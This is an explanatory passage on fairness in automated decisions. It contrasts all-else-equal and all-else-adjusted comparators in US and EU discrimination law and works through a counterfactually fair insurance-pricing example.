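In discrimination law, a comparator is the person with whom a complainant is compared. Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, distinguish two kinds. A university denied tenure to Clara and Mike, who had each published 12 papers, and granted it to Vincent, who had published 18. Mike is Clara's *ceteris paribus* comparator, a man with all else equal. But Clara is a mother, and research suggests that parenthood reduces working time more for women in academia than for men. If it reduced her output by about six papers, Vincent is her *mutatis mutandis* comparator, a man with all else adjusted.

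Ordinary situation testing uses the first kind of comparator, and counterfactual situation testing uses the second. In a model that Álvarez and Ruggieri fitted to the law school data, being non-white lowers an applicant's LSAT score by 4.64 points and being female lowers it by 0.61. Ordinary situation testing would therefore compare a non-white applicant who scored 36 with a white applicant who scored 36, while counterfactual situation testing would use a white applicant who scored about 41. The two comparators are the same when the attribute affects no other feature.

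Under the adjusted score E + I − 4G, a woman comes out 4 points ahead of a man with an identical record, which many people will find hard to accept. The argument for this is that she reached the same record despite a disadvantage, so her record is evidence of greater talent. How much that matters depends on the decision. A scholarship committee looking for potential has good reason to care about talent that circumstances held back, while a hospital hiring a surgeon needs the skill the applicant has now.

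The man can also object that the adjustment relies on averages. Clara lost papers because of motherhood, but a model with sex as the protected attribute would credit every woman with some lost papers, including women without children. Recording parenthood would make the adjustment more precise, but it would require more personal data and another contestable equation. Álvarez and Ruggieri regard both comparators as normative statements about who is similar, and do not claim that the adjusted one is better. They accept the circularity that Fleisher also found in similarity metrics.

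### What discrimination law allows

American courts have used the all-else-equal comparison. Nabi and Shpitser quote a 1996 federal appeals decision in which the question was whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and "everything else had been the same". This fits the doctrine of disparate treatment, which prohibits decision-makers from using the protected attribute. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a complainant can also challenge a neutral rule that harms a protected group, and the employer can defend the rule as a business necessity.

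Neither comparator fully captures American law. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that under Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, a practice is unlawful if sex was a "motivating factor", even though other factors also motivated it. A woman rejected partly because of her sex could meet that test even if the employer would also have rejected a man with her record, or with an adjusted one.

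EU law makes a similar distinction. According to Álvarez and Ruggieri, direct discrimination means using the protected attribute, and a decision-maker cannot in principle justify it. Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral feature that carries information about the attribute. It is lawful if the aim is legitimate and the means are proportionate. They also cite Wachter and colleagues, who argue that the goal of EU law is substantive equality, which means changing the conditions that produce disadvantage. That would support using the adjusted comparator, at least as evidence in a discrimination claim.

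An auditor who compares Clara with Vincent uses sex to examine an earlier decision, whereas an employer who scores applicants by E + I − 4G uses sex to make the decision, and so risks disparate treatment in the United States and direct discrimination in the EU. Since 1991, Title VII has also expressly forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race or sex. But an employer who scores applicants by E + I passes on the whole effect of gender, and may face a claim of disparate impact or indirect discrimination.

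### Insurance premiums

The choice of comparator changes the price of insurance. In the earlier example, drivers' preference for red cars is X = A + U, where A is membership of a protected group and U is aggressiveness. Suppose expected claims are €500 plus €100 for each unit of U. An insurer that ignores group membership predicts aggressiveness as 0.8X − 0.4, while one that uses it can calculate aggressiveness exactly as X − A.

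| Driver | X | U | Premium ignoring the group | Premium using the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group member | 1 | 0 | €540 | €500 |
| Outsider, all else equal | 1 | 1 | €540 | €600 |
| Outsider, all else adjusted | 0 | 0 | €460 | €500 |

If a driver should be compared with someone who has the same taste in cars, the insurer should charge the first two drivers the same, which it can do by ignoring the group. If a driver should be compared with their counterfactual twin, the €540 premium is €80 too high relative to the twin's. Using the group makes premiums match risk in this example because membership affects only the choice of car. Where the attribute affects the risk itself, as sex affects life expectancy, a counterfactually fair premium would have to differ from expected claims.

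Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, describe how regulators have handled this question. The EU's Gender Directive bans the use of gender in insurance pricing, and many insurers there no longer collect it. Ireland goes further in private health insurance, where everyone on the same plan pays the same premium whatever their health, so people at low risk subsidize people at high risk. An intermediate rule requires equal average premiums for men and women who have the same values of certain permitted variables. This rule is equivalent to statistical parity if no variables are permitted, and to ignoring gender if all of them are. Choosing the permitted variables in insurance corresponds to deciding what counts as a business necessity.

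Boonen and colleagues compare pricing methods on accuracy and on group, individual and counterfactual fairness. No single method did best on everything, so they combine several and search for a compromise. Their measure of counterfactual fairness sorts policyholders into sets with similar features other than gender, subtracts men's average premium from women's in each set, and takes the median. This is an all-else-equal comparison, although it is called counterfactual. In the table, it would show no difference between the two drivers who pay €540, and would not capture the €80 difference between the group member and their twin. An insurer that has never recorded its customers' gender could not calculate either difference.
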